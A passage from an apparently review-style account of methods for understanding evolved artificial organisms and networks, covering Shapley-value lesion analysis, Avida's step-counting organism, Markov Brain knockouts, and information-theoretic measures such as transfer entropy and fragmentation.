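This is the case where one part cancels the harm done by another. It explains the paradox, because cutting every connection of neuron 0 removes both the harmful input and the brake. Biologists know of similar effects in animals, such as the Sprague effect, in which damage to one side of a cat's visual cortex impairs its vision and a second lesion elsewhere in the brain partly restores it. Researchers sometimes explain the Sprague effect by the brain's ability to reorganise itself, but the Space Invaders network couldn't change during the tests.

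This explanation doesn't fully account for neuron 0's high Shapley value. If the brake and the harmful input account for everything the neuron does, the neuron as a whole should have a value near zero, because the network plays equally well without it. The high value means it must help when certain combinations of other neurons are missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the value to the self-connection, but they don't identify those combinations.

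They also suggest that evolution added the brake to cancel the harmful input instead of removing it. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the finished network. A line of descent would show which of the two connections came first, and whether the input from neuron −4 was useful before it became harmful.

They also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion results. But the changes in correlation had no such relationship with the Shapley values. The two measures that agreed both came from removing one part at a time, so neither could detect effects that appear only when several parts are removed together, and their agreement was weak evidence that the single-lesion results were right.

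### What an average leaves out

A part can have a Shapley value of ½ because another part can replace it, or because the network fails without it. The table of two-part networks contains both cases, and the values alone can't distinguish them. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated an interaction for each pair of connections. They treated the pair as a single part and found its value, then subtracted the value that each connection has when the other is lesioned.

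If either of two parts is enough, the calculation gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If both are necessary, it gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The brake and the harmful input also give a positive result, 0 − 0 − (−1) = 1, and this pair had the strongest positive interaction in the Space Invaders network. These calculations take a lot of computing time, so the researchers used 100 orders per pair instead of 1,000. They also examined only interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a cutoff that they admit was arbitrary and that affects how many paradoxical pairs they found. Measuring redundancy among three or more parts would require even more computation.

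A study of yeast shows more concretely what gets lost when researchers average over combinations. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, analysed how well yeast survived ultraviolet light after knockouts of five DNA-repair genes. They had results for 21 combinations and predicted the rest of the 32. Then they simplified the results into a formula in which each gene is 1 if intact and 0 if knocked out:

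survival = RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

The fifth gene, CTF18, had too little effect to appear in the formula. Each term needs all of its genes, so by symmetry they share its credit equally. By additivity, each gene's shares can then be summed. The totals are 0.425 for RAD18, 0.247 for REV3, 0.185 for RAD24 and 0.143 for ELG1. The formula predicts that survival falls to zero without RAD18, which a single knockout would show but the value 0.425 does not. Single knockouts therefore remain useful alongside multiple ones. The formula is also more informative than the list of values because it shows which genes depend on which, though it is based partly on predicted results.

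Averages are more useful for ranking parts and for comparing networks. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues used them to measure how evenly the work was spread over an agent's neurons, and found it more evenly spread in agents that had to wait longer. Dixit (2025), in *Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units*, extended the method to networks as large as the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which has tens of billions of parameters. In that work, each unit receives a separate contribution value for every element of the model's output, instead of one number.

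Fakhar and Hilgetag themselves point out that no refinement of this kind shows how a part makes its contribution. A Shapley value measures how much a part matters to a particular score, and that score may have little to do with what the part does.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on the MOS 6502, a processor whose design is fully known. It ran early home computers such as the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. Other researchers had photographed the 6502 under a microscope and built a simulation accurate to each of its roughly 3,500 transistors.

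Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the processor's behaviours. They forced one transistor at a time to stay switched on and checked whether the processor still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The chip's transistors form circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if its program needs a job that the lesion disrupts. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". A different game would probably give a different list of transistors.

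Fakhar and Hilgetag cite Jonas and Kording's study as a reason to lesion several parts at once. Multiple lesions might well reveal that some of the 1,565 apparently idle transistors matter, or that a transistor stuck "on" does harm that removing it wouldn't. But Jonas and Kording tested only single lesions, and redundancy isn't the main problem they describe. The 186 transistors are necessary for one game and not the other two, at least under this kind of lesion. A Shapley value could measure how much a transistor contributes to starting Donkey Kong, but it wouldn't show whether the transistor belongs to an adder, which is the useful question.

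Choosing the behaviour to test more carefully would help more. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single arithmetic operation, because any failure would then point to the circuit responsible for it. Similarly, Saggie-Wexler and colleagues scored only counting and lesioned connections only while the agent counted. This approach works if researchers can already guess what the separate jobs are. Jonas and Kording make the same point about theory when they say that someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one.

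### Estimating how many sites single knockouts miss

Researchers sometimes want to know only how many sites in a genome matter, as a measure of its complexity. In some artificial worlds, organisms' success depends on how they interact, so the only way to test a knockout is to let the altered organism compete against the original. These contests can miss a site because its effect is too small to detect or because another site compensates for its loss.

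*Methods to Estimate Cryptic Sequence Complexity* (Moreno, 2024) proposes three tests for these hidden sites. To find sites with small effects, researchers knock out increasingly large random sets of sites. Larger sets cause a detectable loss more often. How quickly losses become common depends on the number of small-effect sites and the strength of their effects, so researchers can estimate both by fitting a curve to the results.

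To test for redundant sites, researchers knock out sites at random and keep every knockout that causes no detectable loss, until any further knockout would cause one. Thompson had pruned his tone circuit in much the same way. The remaining "skeleton" contains only one site from each redundant group. If researchers repeat the process many times, a redundant site will be missing from most skeletons, but removing it from a skeleton that contains it will cause a large loss. Sites with small effects are often missing too, but removing one from a skeleton causes a much smaller loss.

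A third test estimates the total number of sites that contribute anything, with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Each skeleton is like one night's catch in a set of traps. If many sites appear in only one skeleton, there are probably many others that haven't appeared in any.

| What the test looks for | Sites in the test genome | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with small effects | 1,000 | 30 sites with an average effect of 0.5 | 50 sites with an average effect of 0.35 |
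| Redundant sites | 4,000 | 80 identified | 94 |
| Sites with any effect | 10,000 | 558 | 555 |

Effects are measured relative to the smallest loss that a test can detect. The estimate for small-effect sites was 30 sites with an effect of 0.5 each. Both figures were far off, but the errors partly cancel, since the estimated combined effect is 15 and the true total is 17.5. The test may therefore be better at estimating the total hidden fitness effect than the number of sites that contribute to it.

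The third test gave the best result. Moreno used only five skeletons, which together contained 504 different sites, and the method correctly estimated that about 50 more had never appeared. Many of these were probably redundant. If each site in a redundant group of four is equally likely to survive the pruning, any one of them has a 24% chance of being absent from all five skeletons.

However, Moreno constructed these genomes rather than evolving them. He assigned each site an effect in advance, and the genomes contained no instructions to run. The simulated fitness tests also had no random error, unlike real contests between organisms. Moreno lists dealing with this error as a problem still to solve before the methods can be used on full artificial life systems.

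Evolved genomes could also contain sites that cancel the effects of other sites. Moreno's constructed genomes had none, because a knockout in them could only do harm or make no difference. If someone pruned the Space Invaders network in the same way and removed the harmful input from neuron −4 first, they could then remove the brake on neuron 0 too, and the skeleton would contain neither. If they tested the brake first, they would have to keep it until the input was gone. The brake could then be counted as a part that matters unless they tested it again after removing the input.

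## 2004–2013: tracing execution, and the organism that counted its steps

Knockouts, alone or in combination, show which parts of an organism matter. To find out how those parts work together, researchers usually have to follow the organism step by step as it runs. They can record every variable inside it, but they may still not understand how it works.

### A descendant harder to read than its ancestor

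In *Evolution of Robust Developmental Neural Networks*, Hampton and Adami (2004) tried to explain evolved neural networks gene by gene. Their networks grow from a single cell on a hexagonal grid. Each gene consists of a condition, such as the presence of a certain protein, and the actions that follow, such as dividing, growing a connection or sending a signal.

The handwritten ancestor, called Stochastic, has ten genes and computes NAND. Five genes control cell division, three connect the neurons, one passes on the inputs and one computes NAND. The network looks different each time it grows, but you can tell from the genes why it always works.

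Hampton and Adami then selected for two NANDs at once, A NAND B and B NAND C. They expected evolution to copy the existing genes and adapt the copies, but in Stochastic A, the simpler of the two organisms that succeeded, it had replaced the old method completely. Stochastic A inverts each input, and its output cells switch on if they receive any signal. The first output is therefore (NOT A) OR (NOT B), which equals A NAND B. The researchers hadn't realised that their output cells computed OR. They had also assumed that the task needed at least four time steps, but Stochastic A took three.

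Stochastic A has only seven genes, but Hampton and Adami found it much harder to understand than its ancestor. Some of its conditions and actions appear to do nothing. One gene is active only for about the first three steps of growth, when it makes several cells connect to one of the outputs. They had to combine their reading of the genome with a map of the connections that had grown to work out its method.

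They couldn't explain the other organism, Stochastic B, though they recorded which neurons were active for each of the eight possible inputs. When A and B were 1 and C was 0, no neuron in the network was active, yet the second output was correctly 1. This rules out one explanation, that Stochastic B inverts C as Stochastic A does.

Adami had a similar experience with programs that evolved to add numbers. He told *Discover* magazine (2005) that some of their methods were obvious, while others seemed "completely insane".

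### A path with no warning of its end

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, had more success with an organism in Avida. They were studying how memory evolves, and based their task on experiments in which honeybees learned to follow cues through a maze. Each organism had its own grid, crossed by a path of food. New instructions let the organism step forward, turn 45 degrees left or right, and sense the cell it was on.

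| Cell | Number the sensor returns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary path cell | 0 |
| Right-turn cue, also on the path | 2 |
| Left-turn cue, also on the path | 4 |
| Empty cell off the path | −1 |

An organism's score was the number of different path cells it visited, minus the number of steps it took into empty cells. Each point doubled its reward, so a single step off the path halved it. Revisiting a path cell did not change the score.

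There were four paths, two with only right turns and two with only left turns, and each organism received one at random. The researchers evolved 50 populations from an ancestor that could only reproduce. The run they analysed lasted about 11,200 generations.

An organism can sense only the cell it occupies, so it can't detect the end of the path without stepping past it. The best strategy therefore seemed to be to follow the whole path, take one step past the end and stop. Successful organisms in other populations did this, but one population produced an organism that did so only on left-turn paths. On right-turn paths, it walked to the end, turned round and walked back without ever leaving the path.

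### Changing the paths

To find out how the organism knew when to turn round, Grabowski and colleagues tested it on paths that it had not evolved on.

| Path | What the organism did |
|---|---|
| Familiar left-turn path with a longer end | followed it all, took one step off the end and stopped |
| Familiar right-turn path with a longer end | turned round before the new end |
| Unfamiliar left-turn path | turned the wrong way at the first turn, took a few steps off the path and stopped without reproducing |
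| Unfamiliar, longer right-turn path | followed it all and took one step off the end, but never reproduced |

Lengthening the final stretch of the familiar right-turn path was the most informative change. The organism turned round while there was still path in front of it, so it can't have been responding to the end of the path. It turned at a fixed distance, which suggested that it was counting its steps.

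Judging by its route, the organism appeared to succeed on the unfamiliar right-turn path, but an execution trace showed that it was stuck in a loop and would never reproduce. In an earlier study, *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation* (2009), Grabowski had reported that the same organism did reproduce on an unfamiliar right-turn path, even after she moved the start seven steps further from the first turn. She concluded that the organism's method was fairly general for right turns, whereas the 2013 study calls it brittle. The two studies may have used different paths, in which case one or two test paths were too few to support either conclusion.

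### Two passes through the counting loop

The trace of this organism records its movements and sensor input as well as the registers. The organism has 185 instructions, of which 156 run. On one of the familiar right-turn paths, it executes 1,779 instructions before it reproduces.

Most of the code for following paths is in two loops. The counting loop occupies sites 117 to 132, and the table shows two passes through it on a right-turn path. At the start, the organism is on an ordinary cell, facing north, with 1 in register BX and 0 in CX. The next cell is a right-turn cue.

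| Site | Instruction | First pass, on an ordinary cell | Second pass, on a right-turn cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | h-search | marks the start of the loop | changes nothing |
| 118 | sg-rotate-r | turns right, to north-east | turns right, to north-east |
| 119–120 | if-grt-0, nop-C | CX is 0, so skips site 121 | CX is 128, so continues to site 121 |
| 121 | h-copy | doesn't run | copies one instruction to the offspring |
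| 122 | h-copy | copies one instruction | copies one instruction |
| 123–124 | sg-sense, nop-C | puts 0 in CX | puts 2 in CX |
| 125 | jmp-head | jumps 0 sites | jumps over 2 sites |
| 126 | sg-rotate-l | turns left, back to north | doesn't run |
| 127 | if-equ-X | BX is 1, so continues to site 128 | doesn't run |
| 128 | get-head | puts 128 in CX | puts 128 in CX |
| 129 | sg-move | steps north, onto the cue | steps north-east |
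| 130 | inc | raises BX to 2 | raises BX to 3 |
| 131 | if-n-equ | 2 is not 128, so continues to site 132 | 3 is not 128, so continues to site 132 |
| 132 | mov-head | jumps back to site 117 | jumps back to site 117 |

Every pass begins with a right turn. On an ordinary cell, the organism then turns back left before it steps, so it walks straight. On a right-turn cue, the sensor returns 2, which the organism uses as the length of a jump. The jump skips the left turn, so the organism steps in the new direction.

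BX holds the count, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each step. The get-head instruction, at site 128, copies its own position into CX, so CX holds 128. BX reaches 128 after 127 steps. The two registers are then equal, so if-n-equ skips the jump back to site 117 and the loop ends.

So the organism uses the position of one of its own instructions as a constant. Someone reading these 16 instructions without knowing their position in the genome couldn't predict when the organism would turn round.

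The code also implies that the count can end only if the 127th step starts from a right-turn cue. After the first pass, BX is no longer 1, so on an ordinary cell if-equ-X skips get-head, and CX keeps the 0 from the sensor. From then on, CX holds 128 only when the organism steps off a right-turn cue, which agrees with Grabowski's summary of the loop. If the 127th step starts from any other cell, BX passes 128 and the loop continues.

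This would explain why the organism got stuck on the unfamiliar right-turn path. Grabowski and colleagues explain it less specifically, saying that the cues near the start of that path didn't match the familiar pattern.

When the loop ends on a familiar path, the organism makes four 45-degree turns, which leave it facing backwards. It then walks back along the path, copying one more instruction at each step until its offspring is complete. Since revisiting a path cell carries no penalty, it can finish reproducing without stepping into an empty cell. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolved programs, gives a simpler account in which the organism stops exactly at the end of the trail, leaving out the walk back.

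### The same loop on a left-turn path

On a left-turn path, the loop counts turns instead of steps. The sensor returns 4 at a left-turn cue, so the organism jumps over four instructions, including sg-move, and stays where it is. It then turns 45 degrees to the right and adds 1 to BX. After four passes, BX equals the 4 in CX and the loop ends with the organism facing backwards. The next part of the genome contains the same four right turns that turn the organism round on a right-turn path, and here they make it face forwards again.

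The second loop then moves the organism along the path, turning it left at each cue. When the organism steps into an empty cell, it stops and copies the rest of its genome.

Grabowski had traced the organism's failure on an unfamiliar left-turn path to the distance before the first turn, which came after only two or three steps on the familiar paths. She tested this by moving the starting point closer to the first turn, and the organism then followed that path.

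The code suggests that the distance matters because BX rises with every step as well as every turn. Too many steps before the first left-turn cue therefore make the count of turns wrong. The organism may leave the loop after too few turns, facing the wrong way. If BX has already passed 4, the loop never ends. This fits what the researchers saw: the organism turned the wrong way on one unfamiliar path and stopped at the first cue in Grabowski's earlier test.

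### An instruction that seemed unnecessary

Grabowski and colleagues also knocked out every site in turn, as Lenski and colleagues had done for EQU, but they repeated the test on each type of path. These are the results for the counting loop:

| Type of path on which the organism needs the instruction | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Both | h-search, sg-rotate-r, sg-sense and its nop-C, jmp-head, if-n-equ |
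| Right-turn only | if-grt-0 and its nop-C, sg-rotate-l, if-equ-X, get-head, sg-move |
| Left-turn only | inc, mov-head |
| Neither | both h-copy instructions |

Eight of the 14 instructions that mattered did so on only one type of path. Researchers who tested only left-turn paths would have missed six of them.

The result for inc was puzzling at first because inc does the counting, yet the organism apparently didn't need it on right-turn paths, where it counts to its highest number. To find out why, the researchers knocked out inc again and traced the altered organism on both types of path.

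On the right-turn path, the organism missed the second turn, wandered for a couple of steps and stopped. It lost most of its reward but still reproduced. On the left-turn path, it stopped at the first turn and never reproduced, so it received no reward. The knockout table recorded only whether the organism passed or failed, and reproducing with a small reward evidently counted as a pass.

The trace also showed why the altered organism could still reproduce on the right-turn path. Without inc, BX stays at 0. As soon as the sensor puts 0 in CX, the registers are equal and the loop ends early, which lets the organism continue to its copying code. On the left-turn path, CX is 4 and BX never reaches it, so the organism can't leave the loop.

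In this explanation, BX starts at 0, as it does in Grabowski's earlier account, but in the published trace it starts at 1. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main point about the knockout, but a count that started at 0 would take 128 steps, not 127, to reach 128.

Grabowski's earlier study had used a more sensitive criterion, counting a site as important if knocking it out lowered the organism's reward. By this measure, 50 sites in the whole genome mattered on both types of path, 12 only on right-turn paths and 5 only on left-turn paths. Inc should count as necessary on both types, because removing it sharply lowers the organism's reward on either. Recording the size of each loss would have avoided the puzzle, although the researchers would still have needed a trace to explain how the organism reproduced.

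### From two fragments to a counter

To find out how the loop had evolved, Grabowski and colleagues followed the line of descent back to the original ancestor. They examined fitness along the whole line, and genomes and traces from selected points.

| Approximate generation | Change | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| within the first 7 | the organism gains the ability to move | fitness nearly doubles |
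| 290–364 | jmp-head and then sg-sense appear on either side of a nop-C from the original ancestor | no advantage |
| 1,565–1,585 | three simultaneous mutations produce sg-move, inc and if-n-equ in a row | fitness falls to 97% of the parent's |
| later | the next instruction mutates into mov-head | reward nearly quadruples |
| 3,000 | each fragment is now inside its own loop, and the loops are next to each other | not reported |
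| 3,300 | the two loops become one | none |
| 8,736 | the loop reaches its final form | the organism is perfect on left-turn paths but fails on right-turn paths |
| 9,625 | an insertion before the loop moves get-head to site 128 | the organism succeeds on both types of path |

The fragment with the sensor lets the organism skip instructions according to the cell it is on. The fragment with inc moves the organism one step, adds the step to a count and determines whether to repeat. Both existed thousands of generations before the organism could follow a right-turn path by counting its steps. The strategy for left-turn paths also evolved much earlier, and was earning 84% of the maximum reward by about generation 5,100. Selection on left-turn paths could therefore preserve and improve the loop before it was useful for measuring distance.

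The insertion at generation 9,625 is good evidence that the constant matters. The only difference between parent and offspring was one added instruction outside the loop, which left the loop unchanged but shifted it by one site, moving get-head from site 127 to site 128. If the count can end only at a cue, a parent that counted to 127 would have reached its target one step too early, missed the cue and stayed in the loop. This explains how one instruction could make the difference between failing to reproduce and following the path perfectly.

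### Why 127 steps worked

The researchers had unintentionally made the two right-turn paths alike. Each had exactly 127 steps after its third turn, and their total lengths were almost the same, at 132 and 133 cells. An organism that could not sense the end of a path could therefore still do well by turning round after a fixed number of steps.

Grabowski and colleagues infer that the organism's count evolved to fit this regularity. The match is too close to dismiss, but their explanation is incomplete. The regularity begins at the third turn, while the count in the published trace begins at the start of the path, so 127 steps would leave the organism a few cells short of the end. The full genome in Grabowski's earlier study contains two more sg-move instructions between the loop and the four turns, and these probably cover part of the remaining distance.

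A more direct test would insert a neutral instruction before the loop of the final organism. This would move get-head to site 129 and should prevent the organism from turning round at the usual place. Researchers could also evolve new populations on right-turn paths of varied lengths, where a fixed count would be much less useful. Only one of the 50 original populations evolved to count steps, so researchers would need many populations to detect a difference.

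### How much of the work a computer could do

Avida's software already automated much of the data collection, including running the knockouts, recording the traces and retrieving the ancestors. Grabowski used the same knockout tools on the most common organism from each of nine successful populations. In these organisms, between 4% and 34% of the sites that mattered for following paths mattered on only one type of path, compared with 7% in an organism she wrote by hand. This method compared organisms efficiently, but it didn't explain how any of them worked.

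To explain the step counter, people had to follow the registers through two environments, repeat this for altered organisms, and examine selected ancestors from more than 11,000 generations. Grabowski had made this somewhat easier by adding two instructions that compare BX with a fixed number, which would otherwise take an organism several arithmetic instructions. Path-following also evolved in pilot experiments without these instructions, but she notes that adding them made the genomes simpler to analyse.

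How much work the analysis takes depends on the organism as well as the method. In another experiment, Grabowski evolved organisms on paths that contained both left and right turns. The best one had 218 instructions, more than the step counter, but did most of its walking with a loop of 11. It halved the number from the sensor, so a right-turn cue became 1 and a left-turn cue became 2. Two comparison instructions, which used 1 as their default, then selected the correct turn. This organism also followed unfamiliar paths, because it responded to each cue instead of relying on a fixed distance.

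A computer could do more of the step counter's analysis. A program could line up the traces of an organism with and without inc and report where they first differ. On the right-turn path, this would point to the early exit from the loop. A program could also use dynamic slicing to trace the 128 in CX back to get-head. But the trace of one organism on one path doesn't show why 128 was useful. To find that out, a program would also have to compare the training paths and test the organism on altered ones.

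## 2011–2022: following information through evolved brains

The step counter's trace was readable because its processor runs one instruction at a time and keeps the count in a single register. In a Markov Brain, all the gates work at once, and several nodes may share one piece of information. From 2011, Adami and colleagues used information theory to find where these brains store what they have sensed and how it reaches the motors.

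### How a Markov Brain works

Every node in a Markov Brain is either 0 or 1. Some nodes are sensors, some are motors, and the rest are internal. At each time step, every gate reads its input nodes, looks up the result in its own table and writes that result to its output nodes. A node becomes 1 if any gate writes a 1 to it and 0 otherwise, so a brain can remember a bit only by writing it again at every step.

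*Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes how a genome encodes such a network. The genome is a long list of numbers, and a particular pair, such as 42 followed by 213, marks the start of a gene. Each gene encodes one gate. The numbers after the starting pair give the gate's inputs, outputs and table, so a mutation can rewire a gate or change its logic. A table can also contain probabilities, in which case the same input doesn't always produce the same output.

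In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved Markov Brains to steer an agent through a maze of parallel walls, each with one doorway. While the agent stands in a doorway, one of its sensors reads 1 if the next doorway is to the right, and 0 if it is to the left or straight ahead. This signal disappears when the agent leaves the doorway, so the agent has to remember it until it reaches the next wall.

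The best brain from 64 runs scored 88% of the maximum. A controller the researchers wrote by hand scored only 93%, because they made every gate slightly random. The evolved brain had 17 gates, nine of which mattered, and it used only one of its four internal nodes, node 9. This node becomes 0 after a signal for "right" and 1 otherwise. At the next wall, the agent goes right if node 9 is 0 and left if it is 1.

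### Forcing a node to 0 and to 1

Edlund and colleagues knocked out a node in four ways: they made gates always read it as 0, always read it as 1, always write 0 to it, or always write 1 to it. They used all four because holding a node at 0 has no effect if it is supposed to be 0 anyway.

| What the node does | Effect of forcing what gates read | Effect of forcing what gates write |
|---|---|---|
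| Holds a constant | only one of the two values does harm | only one of the two values does harm |
| Stores or processes information | both values do harm | both values do harm |
| Sensor | harm | none, because the next sensor reading replaces the value |
| Motor that no gate reads | none | harm |

Some brains use a node as a constant to select rows of a gate's table. If the constant is 1, forcing gates to read the node as 1 changes nothing, but forcing them to read it as 0 hurts performance. Node 9 in the maze brain has to be 0 at some walls and 1 at others, so forcing it to either value sends the agent the wrong way at some walls.

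Read and write knockouts of an internal node should have the same effect, because only gates use the node. The two differ for motors, which also move the agent. The best maze brain reads its own left motor to keep the agent moving in the same direction along a wall. A read knockout of that motor removes this memory but still lets the agent move left, whereas a write knockout affects both the memory and the movement.

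The researchers also deleted whole gates, but redundant gates sometimes hid the effect. They then changed single entries in each gate's table and compared the results with how often each input occurred. This helped them work out what each gate did, but they had to analyze every brain separately.

Their study mainly aimed to test measures of a brain's complexity. One of these, integrated information, estimates how much information the whole network processes beyond what its parts process separately. Across the 64 runs, its rank correlation with fitness was 0.94, compared with 0.63 for the information sensors give about the next movement. But integrated information is a single number for the whole brain, so it doesn't show that node 9 stores the direction of the next doorway.

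### Information that the sensors don't supply

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a measure of how much a brain's internal states reveal about the world. They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose memory only repeats what its sensor received. They therefore counted only information that the current sensor readings don't already provide:

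R = H(E|S) − H(E|S, M)

Here E is the state of the world, S is the state of the sensors, and M is the state of the brain's other nodes. R is how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about E when S is already known.

Suppose the next doorway in the maze is on the right half the time. While the agent stands in a doorway, its sensor gives the direction, so R is zero even if node 9 already holds a copy. Once the agent steps out, the sensor always reads 0, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the direction. If node 9 stores the direction reliably, it removes that uncertainty, so R is one bit.

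Marstaller and colleagues measured R in agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, a variant of Beer's circle-and-diamond task. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent had two sensors on each side of a blind spot. Most sensor readings could come from a block of either size, so the agent had to combine readings from different times. The researchers described the world in four bits: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or right of the agent, whether it was large or small, and which way it was moving.

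After 10,000 generations, 18 of 200 Markov Brains handled all 80 starting conditions correctly. R rose with fitness as the brains evolved, and at the end the rank correlation between the two across the 200 runs was 0.55. The brains' movements also came to depend less on what the sensors had just detected. Their nodes carried more information about the world two time steps earlier than about its current state, which makes sense because it takes at least two steps to detect which way a block is moving.

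In the ordinary neural networks that the researchers evolved for comparison, R did not correlate significantly with fitness. The best network got 77 of the 80 conditions right, so a network could perform well without a correspondingly high R. R also covers only the features that the researchers think to include, and it counts information whether or not the brain uses it. A node that holds the block's size could add to R even if no gate reads it, so a knockout is still needed to show that the information affects behaviour.

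### Rules that are exact but hard to understand

Marstaller and colleagues then tried to explain one of the perfect brains. They drew its wiring and used a program to convert its gates into logical rules for eight nodes. These are three of the rules:

| Node | It is 1 at the next step if |
|---|---|
| 4 | sensor 2 and node 5 are both 0, or sensor 2 and node 6 are both 1 |
| 6 | node 4 is 0, and sensor 0 or node 6 is 1 |
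| 12 | sensor 1 and node 7 are both 0, or exactly one of sensor 3 and node 7 is 1 |

Some of this is easy to interpret. Node 6 is a one-bit memory. Sensor 0 switches it on, and it stays on until node 4 switches it off. But node 4 depends on sensor 2 and nodes 5 and 6, and node 5 depends on sensor 2 and three other nodes. Following any one rule soon leads to most of the others, and the rule for node 10 alone has five alternatives. The complete set predicts the brain's next state exactly, but doesn't show how the brain tells a large block from a small one.

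The researchers called such designs "epistemically opaque", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. They meant that people can write down everything a brain does without fundamentally understanding it. A shorter set of rules might be clearer, but finding the shortest one is probably too hard for any practical computer program.

R can still be useful here because it can be calculated for each node and each feature of the world. In this brain, some nodes mainly carried information about one feature and others about several, and their roles changed during evolution. Information about a feature was usually "smeared" over several nodes. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (2018) later compared Markov Brains with two kinds of recurrent neural network and found large differences in how they stored information. In all three, the more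 robust brains tended to have less smearing.

### A gate that hides its inputs

Smearing can make information undetectable in any single node. The second half of node 12's rule, "exactly one of sensor 3 and node 7 is 1", is an exclusive-or, or XOR:

| X | Y | X XOR Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For either value of X, the output is 0 in one row and 1 in the other, and the same is true for Y. So when the inputs are random, neither input alone carries any information about the output.

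Cryptographers use this property in the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key by XOR. The result reveals nothing about the message to someone without the key, but a second XOR with the same key recovers the message. XOR gates in an evolved brain can hide information from researchers in the same way, even though the brain was not selected for secrecy.

### Testing transfer entropy against known wiring

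Neuroscientists often have recordings of neurons but no complete wiring diagram. To infer which neurons influence which, many use transfer entropy, a measure that Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. For the influence of neuron X on neuron Y over one time step, it is

TE = H(Yₜ₊₁|Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁|Yₜ, Xₜ)

The first term is the uncertainty about Y's next state when Y's current state is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains when X's current state is also known. The transfer entropy is one bit if Y copies a random X, but zero if Y is the XOR of X and a third neuron, even though X then affects Y at every step.

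The measure can also attribute an effect entirely to one of two equal causes. Suppose Y's next state is the XOR of X and Y's own current state. The formula treats Y's current state as known, so it attributes the full bit to X.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, tested how much this matters in practice, using Markov Brains whose wiring they knew. They evolved 100 populations for each of two tasks. In motion detection, a brain with two light sensors had to report whether a stimulus was moving one way, the other way or not at all. In sound localisation, a brain with two "ears" had to identify which of five directions a sound came from, using the delay between its arrival at each ear.

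Each brain had 16 neurons, and every gate had two inputs and one output. The researchers recorded all the neurons while the brain responded to every possible stimulus in its task. They calculated the transfer entropy between each pair of neurons and counted any value above zero as a link. For comparison, they used the gates to work out the real links, leaving out connections that never affected the receiving neuron.

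| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 7.92 | 9.14 |
| Gates whose knockout lowers performance | 5.23 | 7.13 |
| Real links found | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Real links missed | about 2.5 | about 2.7 |
| False links | 19.0 | 45.1 |

The figures cover the 98 brains that detected motion perfectly and the 71 that localised sound perfectly. The numbers of missed links follow from the reported hit rates of 73.1% and 78.7%.

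False links were a much bigger problem than missed ones. Only about a quarter of the links that transfer entropy indicated in the motion detectors were real, and less than a fifth of those in the sound localisers. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 18.5% make the method look more accurate because they are shares of the links that don't exist, which are most of the 256 possible links in a 16-neuron brain. Some of the false links ran in the opposite direction to the real flow of information.

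Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed links to XOR gates and to gates such as AND, which partly hide their inputs. They think false links arise when signals happen to match, for example because they repeat in a regular pattern. Chance matches are likely in such small data sets, since a complete recording of a sound localiser has five trials of four snapshots each. Repeating the trials would produce the same data, because the brains contain no randomness.

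These recordings were free of noise and included every neuron, which biologists can rarely achieve. Longer recordings from animals might produce fewer chance matches but wouldn't solve the problem with XOR, because the formula considers one source at a time. *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* acknowledges this limitation but uses transfer entropy to compare recurrent networks produced by two training methods.

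### The smallest set that predicts an outcome

Instead of testing nodes one at a time or in pairs, researchers can test every combination. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, built a method on this idea. They choose a feature Y to predict, which can be a fact about the world or the next state of a node. They then look for sets of nodes S that satisfy

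I(S;Y) ≥ θH(Y)

where θ is the share of the uncertainty about Y that the set has to remove. With θ = 1, the set must predict Y perfectly. A set that meets this condition is a distinct informative set if it contains no smaller set that also meets it. The feature's fragmentation is the number of nodes in its smallest such set.

The results form a fragmentation matrix, with a row for each feature and a column for each combination of nodes. Each entry is the share of the feature's entropy that the combination accounts for. This is the matrix for three simple gates with random inputs, with the fragmentation for θ = 1 added at the end:

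| Feature | X alone | Y alone | X and Y | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X AND Y | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 2 |
| X XOR Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

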